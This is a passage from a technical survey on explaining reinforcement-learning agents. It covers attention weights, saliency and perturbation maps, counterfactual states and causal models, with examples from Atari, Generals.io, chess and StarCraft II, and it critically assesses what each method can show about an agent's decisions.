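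They also trained a new set of guards against attackers drawn at random from all the earlier strategies, and the reward of these guards rose steadily instead of oscillating. Comparing the two sets of guards on the same decoy would help interpret the map. If the weight on attacker 9 rose earlier in the guards with broader training, that would suggest guard 1 had learned the delay from the attackers it trained against.

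### A head that locates the enemy general

Researchers can go beyond a single illustrated episode by comparing the attention weights with a fact that they know and the agent doesn't. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) does this with the successor to the Generals.io agent that set up islands in enemy territory. In the game, a player's base is called the general, and fog hides every cell that is not next to the player's own territory. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against its predecessor and beat the human whom the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67.

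The network is a transformer, which consists mainly of attention layers. It divides the board into 64 patches of 3 × 3 cells and represents each patch by a vector. It has seven layers with eight heads each, and each head computes attention separately with its own queries, keys and values. Straka and colleagues looked through these 56 heads for patterns that a human player would recognise. Most had no clear interpretation. Many heads also seemed to change function when the game changed, for example at the first contact with the enemy, so a label that fits a head in the opening may be wrong ten turns later.

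One head in the sixth layer was an exception. In a self-play game, its weights first formed a broad band around the agent's base. After the first contact, they narrowed to about a third of the map. Eleven turns later they were mostly on a single region, although the agent had not seen the opponent in between. As one possible interpretation, Straka and colleagues suggest that the lack of an attack had made it less likely that the opponent was based in the closer regions, since an opponent based there could already have arrived.

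They then checked the head in 2,048 self-play games totaling 1.5 million turns. On each turn, they compared the patch that the head weighted most with the true position of the enemy general.

| Stage of the game | Largest weight on the general's patch | Within one patch | Average distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
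| General seen | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% | – |

Once the agent has seen the general, the network receives the general's location as an input, so the 94 per cent shows only that the head can find a marker on the board. The middle stage, while the general is still hidden, is more interesting. The 32 per cent there is far more than luck could produce over so many games, even though Straka and colleagues picked the best of 56 heads. But random guessing is a weak baseline. The rules place the generals at least 17 steps apart, so the hidden general is unlikely to be near the agent's own base, and the place of first contact is a further clue. Comparing the head with a simple rule that uses both facts would be more informative.

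The network played against itself in these games, so the result also depends on how it plays. If the head relies on an attack arriving promptly, a human who waits could mislead it. Such tricks work well in Generals.io, where players often feint towards one side or march around through the fog.

Even a perfect match would show only that the weights contain information about the general. Straka and colleagues state that their results do not establish a causal role for the head in the agent's decisions. They read the weights from the "value token", a vector in the part of the network that estimates the chance of winning, while a different part chooses the moves. The head could therefore strongly affect the estimate but have little effect on where the army goes. To find out, someone would have to switch the head off during play.

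### Attention as a bottleneck

In FortAttack and Generals.io, researchers read attention weights from networks built to win. A network can also be designed so that its attention weights have to affect its decisions. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) does this for 57 Atari games. The agent processes the screen into a grid of 27 × 20 cells, each with a key and a value. A second network, which has a memory and chooses the actions, sends four queries to the grid at each step and receives four weighted sums of the values in return. These sums and the previous action and reward are the only information it receives about the current situation.

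This bottleneck removes one of the difficulties with the worked example, because a cell's value can't affect the action at a step where its weight is zero, however large the value is. The bottleneck doesn't have to make the agent play worse. The agent with it had a median score of 407 per cent of a human player's, compared with 285 per cent for a standard network without it.

Mott and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. First, they set every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero in trained agents for four games. The scores hardly changed, so the agents didn't depend on information from the parts of the map with low weights. Second, in *Seaquest*, where the player controls a submarine, they painted an extra fish into the picture at a time and place where no fish had ever appeared in training. The agent's weights moved to the fish, and the agent approached and fired. Because the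 fish existed only in the picture, the shot had no effect, and the agent turned back and fired again. Adding the fish was an intervention, so this is evidence that the fish caused the shots.

Some of the maps also revealed habits that one would not guess from the objects' positions. In *Space Invaders*, large weights were on empty spots on either side of the player's ship. The agent moved away when a projectile crossed one of these spots, which Mott and colleagues call tripwires.

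Before attention begins, however, the network that processes the screen mixes neighbouring areas together and carries over information from earlier frames. The value of a bright cell can therefore include information about what happened in a dark cell next to it a moment ago. Mott and colleagues acknowledge that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making".

Atari enemies follow fixed programs, so an agent can cover them with tripwires more easily than it could cover an opponent that learns. A learning opponent would be rewarded for approaching where the agent's attention weights are small, as attacker 9 did. In a contest, an attention bottleneck could therefore make the agent easier to exploit as well as easier to explain.

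### How concentrated the weights are

Attention weights can also show how an agent's treatment of the others changes during training. There are millions of maps, too many to inspect individually, so researchers summarise each set of weights by its entropy, *H* = −Σ *αⱼ* log *αⱼ*. The entropy is 0 when one player has all the weight and reaches its maximum, log *n*, when *n* players have equal weights. With natural logarithms, the weights 0.88 and 0.12 have an entropy of 0.37, about half the maximum of 0.69 for two players.

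Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tracked this number in two cooperative tasks. In one, four rovers that can't see their surroundings have to reach their destinations. Each rover is paired at random with one of four towers, which guides it by sending one of five signals. During training, different rovers came to use different combinations of the four attention heads. In the other task, agents collected treasure for a shared reward, and all of them used the heads in much the same way. Iqbal and Sha attribute this difference to the rewards, which are separate for each pair in the rover task.

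The rover's attention weights also matched its known pairing with a tower. The largest weight was on the paired tower, and when the researchers changed the pairing, the largest weight moved to the new tower. Nothing in the training specified which pairings the network should attend to.

These weights belong to the critic, which, like the pursuer drones' value network, is used only in training. The policies that move the rovers contain no attention between agents, so the weights don't directly explain the rovers' actions. They show whose behaviour mattered for estimating a rover's reward, which can help explain what the rover learned in training but not why it turned left at a particular moment.

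Iqbal and Sha also replaced the learned weights with equal ones and trained again. Performance fell sharply in the rover task. In the treasure task and in a third task, where agents spread out over several landmarks, equal weights did about as well as learned ones. The critic didn't need to weight agents differently in those two tasks, so there is little point in interpreting which agent had the largest weight.

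Iqbal and Sha designed the method for competitive games too, but they tested it only on cooperative tasks. Entropy would need particular care in competitive games because it measures how concentrated the attention weights are, not which agent they focus on. A guard that attends only to a decoy has the same entropy as one that attends only to the real threat.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

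The strictest tests of attention come from research on language, where a dispute began in 2019 over whether the weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that classify texts, answer questions about them or judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if the weights faithfully explain a prediction, words with large weights should also be important by other measures, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

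The comparison used two measures of importance. One is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when an input changes slightly. The other is how much the output changes when a word is removed. Agreement between the rankings was measured with Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The agreement between attention and gradients averaged 0.37 for film reviews, but only about 0.1 for messages about hockey and baseball. In most tasks, gradients and removal agreed considerably better with each other than with attention.

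To test whether different attention weights lead to different predictions, Jain and Wallace changed the weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. One film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the original map suggested that the network had called the review negative because of the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasized "was" instead and left the prediction the same. Such alternatives existed for a large share of the texts, and even shuffling the weights at random often made little difference. The exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words determine the prediction. When a record mentioned the disease, moving the weight away from those words changed the prediction.

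Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the altered weights. The parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it, but Jain and Wallace changed the weights without using those parts. They also searched for new weights separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so it is not surprising that a search can adjust 179 weights and preserve a single output. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that something can be an explanation without being the only possible one.

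They proposed four tests of their own.

- **Equal weights.** They trained networks with every weight fixed at the same value. On news articles, the score (F1, which has a maximum of 1) was 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned weights. For diabetes it dropped from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news tasks from the discussion with the remark that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".
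- **Different random starts.** They trained the same network eight times to see how much the weights vary by chance. For records without diabetes they varied a lot, so a strange set of weights found by a search is less impressive there.
- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the learned weights to a much simpler network that looks at each word in isolation. For diabetes it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.699 with weights that it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
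- **A trained impostor.** They trained a second network to make the same predictions as the original on all texts while using weights as different as possible.

On film reviews, the impostor model matched the original's score with clearly different weights, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found text by text. But the simple network scored only 0.700 with the impostor's weights, compared with 0.905 with the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something real about which words matter. This is fair, but the test doesn't quite show whether attention explains a model's predictions. Weights that help another network do the task needn't be the reason the original network made a given prediction.

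The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that a network can make the same predictions with different attention weights, and they warn against reading the weights as the one faithful account of a decision. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations, but people who ask why an agent did something usually want a faithful explanation.

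Later work has narrowed the result without overturning it. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* tried to train impostors for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not obtain different weights. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) changed how the original network is trained, and found that impostors then had to give up more accuracy to make their weights different. So how much the weights can vary depends on the task and the training. As evidence against attention as an explanation, *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) cites an experiment by Serrano and Smith, who altered weights and found that the largest ones often did not mark the inputs that mattered most. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks in which attention and gradients agree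 well, and still concluded from experiments with people that attention maps are unsuitable as explanations. However, they measured trust and reliance, not faithfulness.

### From texts to games

*The elephant in the interpretability room* points out that the dispute is mostly about simple text classifiers with a single attention step, so the results may not apply to a transformer. For agents, the likely cause of the poor agreement is more useful than the numbers. Jain and Wallace suspected that it arises before the attention step. Their main network first reads the whole text in both directions, so each word's vector already contains information about its neighbours when the network computes the word's weight. When they used a simpler network that processes each word separately, the agreement between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

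FortAttack computes each attacker's vector from that attacker's state alone, so a weight on attacker 9 does refer to attacker 9. In the Generals.io agent, five layers mix the patches before the notable head computes its weights. A large weight on a patch therefore means that the head reads the vector stored at that place, which may contain information from anywhere on the board. The bright spot still matches the general's position, but that doesn't show that the head is using information from the cells under it.

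Researchers could apply all four of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests to a guard in FortAttack. They could train guards with equal attention weights and see whether they defend the fort just as well, as Iqbal and Sha did for their critics. They could also train several guards from different random starts, present the same decoy to each, and compare the attention maps to see whether a late reaction to attacker 9 is typical or an accident of one training run. Giving the guard's attention weights to a simpler network could show whether those weights identify the attackers that matter.

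The impostor comparison is harder to apply to competing agents, because it is harder to establish that two guards behave the same. Researchers can compare two text classifiers on every text in a fixed collection. Two guards, however, may choose the same actions in every recorded game and still differ in positions that the recorded attackers never reached, and an attacker that learns would search for those positions. A researcher would therefore have to train new attackers against both the guard and its impostor before concluding from their identical play that the guard's attention weights are irrelevant.

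### Rewarding attention for agreeing with gradients

If attention and gradients often disagree, one response is to train the network until they agree. Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, did so with agents that manage a mobile network. The task is cooperative. Three agents divide power, bandwidth and computing capacity between three kinds of traffic, such as urgent control signals and video. The method is called AE-MAPPO, and its reward includes a bonus for explainability with three parts:

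*E* = 0.3 *E*(sparse) + 0.3 *E*(consistent) + 0.4 *E*(faithful).

The sparse part is 1 − *H*/log *d*, where *H* is the entropy of the weights and *d* is the number of inputs, so concentrated weights score higher. Weights of 0.88 and 0.12 would score 0.47. The consistent part rewards similar weights in similar situations. The faithful part is the correlation between the weights and |∂*U*/∂*s*|, the rate at which the network's overall performance *U* changes with each input *s*.

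In a simulated emergency, urgent signals were arriving too late. The agents moved power and bandwidth from video to the urgent traffic within 18 milliseconds, and the delay fell from 1.15 to 0.98 milliseconds. Meanwhile, the attention weights pointed to an overflowing buffer and interference from the video traffic. Fatehi and colleagues call these explanations faithful because the agents use the same weights to choose their actions.

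Using attention weights to compute a result doesn't guarantee that they explain it. The worked example with the two attackers also uses its weights to compute the result, and the largest weight still belongs to the smaller contribution. The bonus for faithfulness doesn't solve this problem, because *U* measures how well the mobile network performs, not what the policy does. The weights earn the bonus by marking the inputs on which success depends, whether or not those inputs influenced the decision. Training with the bonus could therefore make the map look better without making the decision easier to explain. For example, the map might show a large ring around attacker 9, whose approach was about to make the guard lose, while the guard kept shooting at attacker 8.

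Using the gradient of the policy's own output would be closer to what Jain and Wallace measured. The comparison would still be a weaker test, because agreement that was rewarded during training is not independent evidence. A separate check would be to change the attention weights and see whether the allocation changes, which Fatehi and colleagues don't report doing.

The method is also harder to use in a contest. Fatehi and colleagues can calculate the gradient of *U* because they have formulas for delay, throughput and reliability. No such formula exists for the chance of holding a fort, because it depends on what the attackers have learned. A trainer could estimate that chance from games against the current attackers, but the estimate would go out of date as they changed, and so would the weights rewarded using it.

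## Altering the input and watching the decision

Only some networks have attention weights, and even in those, an input with a large weight can have little influence on the output. A researcher can measure influence in any network by changing part of the input and recording how the output changes. Because this is an intervention, the effect can't be due to anything else that varied in the recorded games. It is still uncertain whether the change was sensible and how much the network's response to it explains.

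The usual result is a saliency map, which shows how strongly each part of the input affects the network's output. Researchers compute these maps from gradients or by perturbation, which means altering the input one part at a time. Gradient maps take little compute, but they measure the network's reaction to tiny changes that may correspond to nothing in the game, and someone can distort them with noise too faint to see.

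### Blurring one spot at a time

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that perturbs each frame *I* of a game. Later work often uses this method for comparison.

1. They make a blurred copy *A* of the whole frame.
2. They choose a point and mix the two pictures: *I′* = *I* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *A* ⊙ *M*. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. *M* is a round spot with soft edges and its largest values at the chosen point, so *I′* is blurry there and sharp elsewhere.
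3. They give both frames to the network and compare its logits *ℓₐ*, the numbers that softmax turns into action probabilities. The point's score is *S* = ½ Σ (*ℓₐ*(*I*) − *ℓₐ*(*I′*))², where the sum runs over all actions *a*.
4. They repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down, and colour the frame according to the scores.

The blur only makes the ball's position less certain. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges and a colour that the network might react to.

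The score can rank a region that has no effect on the agent's action probabilities above one that reverses its preference. Suppose an agent has logits of 2 for "up" and 0 for "down". Blurring the ball changes them to 0 and 1, which reverses the agent's preference and gives a score of ½(4 + 1) = 2.5. Blurring the scoreboard raises both logits by 2, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged but gives a score of ½(4 + 4) = 4. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because they produced sharper maps than probabilities did.

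To check the method on a case with a known answer, the researchers added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded an expert's most probable move, and trained agents to imitate the expert. Control agents got random hints. The two groups played so similarly that they couldn't be told apart by watching. In all three games tested, however, the maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

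In the researchers' best-known example, an agent trained on Pong beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. After watching the games, they first thought the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But in the maps, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle as it lined up the shot, not even the ball. The researchers concluded instead that the agent had learned a fixed sequence of moves that works because this opponent is fully predictable.

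The conclusion is plausible, but the map doesn't rule out a lure. A memorised sequence can still draw the opponent to the bottom of the screen, and its success may depend on doing so. The map shows which pixels influence the agent's moves at one moment, not what those moves achieve. The agent also has a memory, and Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the latest frame, so it may still have had information from earlier frames about where the ball was going. They don't report a direct test, such as playing the agent against an opponent that moves differently to see whether the kill shot fails.

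### Isolating the chosen action

A blur map shows what affects the output as a whole, which can include much that is unrelated to the action in question. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Explain Your Move* with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's queen and rook. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but earlier methods mark it as important because removing it makes White's position much worse.

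Their method, SARFA, needs the value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of each action before and after the change. It combines two quantities.

- **Specificity** is the change in the chosen action's standing relative to the others. Softmax turns the values into shares, and Δ*p* is the drop in the chosen action's share.
- **Relevance** is high when the change leaves the other actions' standing among themselves alone. The method computes their shares without the chosen action and measures how far those shares move with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is 0 if they don't move. Then *K* = 1/(1 + *D*).

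The score is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, 2*K*Δ*p*/(*K* + Δ*p*), which is low if either quantity is low. The table shows this calculation for an invented position with three legal moves.

| Piece removed | Value of chosen move | Value of second move | Value of third move | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
| A queen that helps everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A knight that the chosen move needs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.59 |
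| An enemy pawn that spoils the second move | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |

The score correctly excludes the queen. Puri and colleagues also want a low score for pieces like the pawn, which don't affect the chosen move's value, but with so few moves the relevance term only lowers the pawn's score from 0.50 to 0.46. It is also debatable whether the pawn's score should be low. Without the pawn, the program would have played the second move, so the pawn is a good answer to the contrastive question "why this move instead of that one?"

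Puri and colleagues compared SARFA's maps with the pieces that three strong players marked as important in 100 chess puzzles. An important piece scored higher than an unimportant one about 92 per cent of the time. They also gave puzzles to 40 club players, who solved 57 per cent without a map, 72 per cent with a SARFA map and 41 per cent with a blur-style map. With maps from another earlier method, which uses only the drop in the chosen action's value, they solved 25 per cent, although the paper's text describes those maps as slightly better than none. These results show that SARFA marks the pieces that matter in the puzzle. Because a strong program finds the right move, the same pieces probably influence the program's choice, but neither experiment tests this.

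SARFA fits games of hidden choices less well because it assumes that the agent always takes the highest-valued action. At the equilibrium of the two-gate game, both gates have the same value to the attacker, so softmax would give them equal probabilities, although the attacker goes right more often. If the left gate becomes worth more and both sides adapt, the attacker's probabilities change, but the two values are still equal, so SARFA gives the gate's worth a score of 0. For a mixed strategy, a researcher should compare the policy's own probabilities before and after changing the input.

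Puri and colleagues name three further limits. Removing pieces can't show that an empty square matters, as it often does in chess. Some removals produce impossible positions, such as a board without a king. The method also tests only one piece at a time. If two pieces guard the same square, removing either may change nothing, so neither gets a high score. RISE, another method in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021), perturbs the input with many random masks, and a single mask can hide both pieces.

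### What researchers have claimed from saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how people use these maps. They reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four saliency methods and found 46 claims about agents in 11 of them. All 46 treated the salient areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. Four of the untested claims are about the Pong agent and its kill shot, and another is about the tripwires that Mott and colleagues saw in *Space Invaders*.

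One of the tested claims took little effort to check. Maps suggested that an agent playing *Ms. Pac-Man* had memorised its route, so the researchers placed an extra pellet right next to the route. The agent went past without eating it.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention by what else changes along with the pixels.

| Intervention | State of the game | Concept in question | Example |
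|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Same | Same | Adding noise to the picture |
| Semantics-preserving | Changes | Same | Mirroring a symmetrical position |
| Fat-hand | Changes | Changes | Moving the agent somewhere else |

Saliency methods mostly distort the image. Blurring a ball leaves it in the same place in the game, and no real game produces a picture with one blurry spot. Claims about agents concern things like tunnels and enemies, so Atrey and colleagues argue that testing those claims requires changing the game itself. In research on causal models, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that also changes something it should have left alone.

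To make a claim testable, they recommend writing it in a fixed form:

{concepts *X*} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation *R*}, resulting in {behaviour *B*}.

They then tested three such claims in Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games whose state a researcher can edit.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often dig a tunnel through one side to get the ball behind the wall. The claim was that bricks are salient because the agent has learned to recognize a partly finished tunnel and aims at it. If so, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it is. Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways and mirrored them, with and without the ball and paddle. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right, so its saliency depended partly on its location.

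*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) cites this test as refuting the idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels. That claim is too strong, because the test measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent might aim at a tunnel on the left even if its saliency map looks different. The agent may also have rarely encountered a tunnel on that side in training.

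In Amidar, a game similar to *Pac-Man*, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues tested four changes to the display. They reset the score to zero now and then, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent earned less in every case, usually because it died early. This is good evidence that the score influenced its decisions, as the map suggested. But the map looked much the same under all four changes, although they harmed the agent to different degrees. For one saliency method, which masks whole objects, the change in reward correlated only weakly with the change in saliency, at most 0.27 across the four changes. Atrey and colleagues say that only one of these four correlations is statistically significant, but their own table shows that three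 are.

**The enemies in Amidar.** Enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify close enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object-masking method showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. With the blur method, closer enemies were more salient in ordinary play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, they could detect this relation for only one of the five, with a correlation of −0.13. The pattern in ordinary play probably came mostly from something else that changes with distance, although the samples for the other four enemies were smaller.

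Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for forming hypotheses but unreliable as explanations. Their experiments support this for the three claims they tested. They used one training method and two games, and neither game has an opponent that learns.

### Moving, removing and mirroring a decoy

The same form works for claims about competing agents. Suppose a guard turns right towards a charging attacker while another attacker approaches quietly from the left, as in FortAttack. A map shows the charging attacker as salient, and somebody says that the guard follows the decoy. In this form, the claim is that the charging attacker is salient because the guard has learned to treat a fast approach as the main threat, so it turns towards that attacker.

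Two other explanations would account for the same turn. The guard may turn right out of habit because its training opponents usually charged from that side, or it may aim at the nearest attacker regardless of that attacker's speed. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Change to the position | Follows the charge | Habit of turning right | Aims at the nearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy moved to the left, at the same distance | Left | Right | Left |
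| Decoy removed | No right turn | Right | Left |
| Whole position mirrored | Left | Right | Left |
| Decoy stopped where it is | No right turn | Right | Right |

Moving and mirroring the decoy can reveal that the guard is only following a habit, but only the last change clearly distinguishes a reaction to speed from one to distance. A researcher should examine the guard's actions as well as its attention map, because the Breakout test did not examine actions.

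Mirroring a position preserves its meaning only if the arena is symmetrical and the researcher also mirrors every velocity and orientation. Moving the decoy out of the guard's range is a fat-hand intervention, meaning that it changes more than the distraction. Removing the decoy always does this, because the guard then faces a weaker team and a different action may be best.

Removal can also create a state that the agent never encountered in training. A Pong agent, for example, has never seen a court without a second paddle. Training adjusts the network only on the inputs that occur, so its output on such a picture may be arbitrary. Similarly, the racing drones' network always receives six numbers for the rival's position and velocity, and no combination of values means "no rival". Setting them all to zero describes a motionless rival at the coordinate origin. Pasumarti and colleagues' comparison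 with a crashed rival was safer, because races can contain one.

A position can be unrealistic even when every player is present. In self-play, an opponent's position depends partly on the agent's earlier moves. If a researcher puts the opponent somewhere that no trained opponent would go, the agent's reaction may be weak evidence of how it decides in real games. Moving the opponent only slightly, towards positions from recorded games, reduces this risk. The researcher can also check how often similar positions occurred in training before relying on the result.

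### Following attribution through training

Some recent work does test predictions from saliency maps. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) tracked what agents rely on as they learn. By "attention" they mean attribution, the share of the output that a method assigns to each part of the input, not attention weights. Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the network's output among the units of the previous layer and repeats this back to the pixels, keeping the total the same. They then add up the attribution for the pixels of each object, such as the ball or a paddle, and average over 50 fixed images.

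In Breakout, agents trained by deep Q-learning or a variant of it ended with about 60 per cent of the attribution on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with two methods that adjust the policy directly. If these figures reflect what the agents use, recolouring the bricks should harm the first group more. When the bricks were recoloured, the first group lost nearly all of its reward, while the second played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and a wall, which had little attribution, made no measurable difference to either group. The first group's weakness would not have shown in normal game scores, because the variant of Q-learning scored about as well as the other two methods.

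A second experiment, by Beylier and colleagues, used something closer to a decoy, an extra ball in Pong. Returning this ball earned a reward for some agents and nothing for others. Afterwards, they gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the two balls. Agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of attribution, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. Agents for which the second ball was worthless still gave it some attribution and sometimes went for it.

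These tests are convincing because the researchers used the attribution to predict behaviour and then measured that behaviour. They also repeated the main comparisons with gradient and perturbation maps and got similar results. However, the totals depend on objects labelled in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can obscure relations such as distances and velocities, which feints depend on.

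Because the 50 pictures stay the same throughout training, any change in attribution must come from the network. This method would need adapting for self-play, since pictures from early games wouldn't show the tactics that opponents invent later. A researcher could keep a separate set of pictures from each stage of training and test every saved copy of the agent on all the sets.

### Masks that keep only what the decision needs

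Instead of altering one spot after another, a researcher can train a second network to find everything that the agent doesn't need. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that play Atari games. The second network gives each pixel a number *g* between 0 and 1, and multiplying the picture by these numbers darkens the parts with low values. The agent itself stays fixed. Training minimises

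Σ *γᵗ* [*L*(*π*(masked), *π*(full)) + *α* |*v*(masked) − *v*(full)|] − *β* Σ (1 − *g*),

where *L* is a distance between the agent's action probabilities with the masked and the full picture, *v* is its estimate of future reward, and *γ* discounts later steps. The first sum is small if the agent behaves as before, and the second rewards hiding as much as possible. The constant *α* sets how much the estimate of reward counts, and *β* sets how dark the picture becomes. The choice of *β* therefore partly determines which objects look important.

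To compare methods, Shi and colleagues trained new policies that could see only the pixels each method selected.

| Game | Learned mask | SARFA | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enduro* | 2,903 | 2,369 | 1,741 | 819 |
| *Seaquest* | 2,517 | 2,085 | 1,830 | 836 |

The learned mask kept the most useful information. However, a new policy can learn to use whatever information it gets, so its score doesn't show what the original agent relied on. The original agent's unchanged behaviour is better evidence, but shows only that the remaining pixels are enough to produce that behaviour. If two cues carry the same information, the mask can drop either one, even if the agent normally uses both.

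Such overlap can mislead, as an experiment with older frames shows. The agents receive the last four frames together. Hiding part of any one of the three earlier frames did little harm, but hiding parts of the last three together brought the agent close to collapse. Testing each frame alone would have made the earlier ones look nearly irrelevant.

Shi and colleagues call the remaining pixels causal in the economist Clive Granger's sense, in which a cause helps to predict its effect. This is a weaker sense than that of a structural causal model. They also object to Atrey and colleagues' conclusion. They argue that Atrey and colleagues' test doesn't work for agents with a memory, and that saliency should reveal what the model relies on rather than what people find sensible. Atrey and colleagues partly concede the first limitation. The second objection is fair for a map taken alone, but most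 of the claims in the survey did use human concepts such as aiming.

Lu and colleagues build the masks into the agent's training, dividing the reward into components and learning one mask for each. In the Atari game *Gopher*, for example, the agent scores for hitting the gopher and for filling holes, and the two masks should show different parts of the scene. Each mask has to keep enough to predict its own component (sufficiency), keep as little else as possible (sparsity), and overlap little with the other masks (orthogonality). In one version, the agent estimates its future reward from the masked state only, so hidden parts can't affect the estimates. This makes the masks more faithful explanations than masks fitted after training, but the method can't be used to explain an existing agent.

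They treat the displayed score as an example of something with no causal influence, and train the network to ignore changes to such things. The Amidar agent died early when the displayed score changed, so the score clearly influenced it. These can both be true because the Amidar agent was trained without that constraint.

The method needs several kinds of reward, so it is of little use in a game that rewards only winning. The drone race would suit it better. One mask could cover the points for gates and another the penalty for crashing, which might show whether the agent treats the rival as a competitor or as an obstacle.

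### The smallest change that changes the action

A counterfactual state *s′* is the state closest to the real input *s*, as measured by a distance *d*(*s*, *s′*), in which the agent would prefer a different action from the one it took. For the guard, the explanation might be "If the attacker on the left had been two steps closer, the guard would have turned left." This answers a contrastive question directly, and anyone with the network can check it by feeding in *s′*.

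The smallest change in pixels is often useless as an explanation, because faint noise can change a network's action while the picture looks the same to a person. The method therefore needs a rule for which states are realistic. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares two approaches in a software library called EARL. GANterfactual-RL trains a network on recorded states to turn a state where the agent takes one action into a convincing state where it takes another. RACCER searches for states that the agent can reach by acting, and gives priority to short paths that the agent's policy is likely to take.

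Both approaches were tested on an agent that moves bicycles between five hire stations, and each found an explanation for 99 of 100 selected decisions. All the states found by searching met basic rules, such as a station not holding more bicycles than it has room for, compared with 82 per cent of the generated states. The generator needed more than half a day of training but then produced each state in under a millisecond, while each search took between 35 and 191 seconds. One version of RACCER searches forwards for what could still change the decision, and another goes back and alters earlier actions, which comes close to replaying a game.

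Gajcin and colleagues note that researchers have so far applied such methods in reinforcement learning mostly to simple grid worlds and Atari games. The bicycle task has no opponent either. In a contest, the reachable states depend on what the opponent would do, so a search needs a model of the opponent as well as the agent. The rules would have allowed the attacker on the left to be two steps closer, but perhaps no attacker trained against this guard would have approached that fast.

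Mixed strategies raise a further problem, because an agent such as the attacker in the two-gate game may choose different actions in exactly the same state. Its action can then change with no change to the input, so the researcher has to look instead for the smallest change that moves an action's probability past some threshold. The explanation then depends on the threshold. Several equally small changes may also exist, each suggesting a different reason. For example, the guard might also have turned left if the charging attacker had been slower, and the method doesn't determine which of the two answers a person should see.

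## Fitting causal models to recorded games

Altering an input shows how a network reacts at one moment, but not how the resulting action affects the rest of the game, such as how a building put up now leads to a larger army five minutes later. Self-play produces thousands of recordings of whole games, which contain information about these long-term effects. A researcher can fit a structural causal model to the recordings and draw it as a graph, with arrows from direct causes to their effects. The model's equations always come from the recordings, but the graph can come from a person, statistical tests or regression.

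### A hand-drawn graph for StarCraft II

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players collect resources, construct buildings and train armies. Supply depots let a player support more units, and barracks train soldiers. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained an agent on a simplified one-against-one version with four actions and nine variables. Their action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow is labelled with an action. For example, the numbers of depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains soldiers. A variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that can change it.

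The method has four steps.

1. A person draws the graph. Its arrows end at the variables that bring reward, here the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed.
2. During training, the program stores the state, action, reward and next state at every step.
3. It draws random batches of these steps and fits the equations by regression. A step in which the agent built a depot updates only the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.
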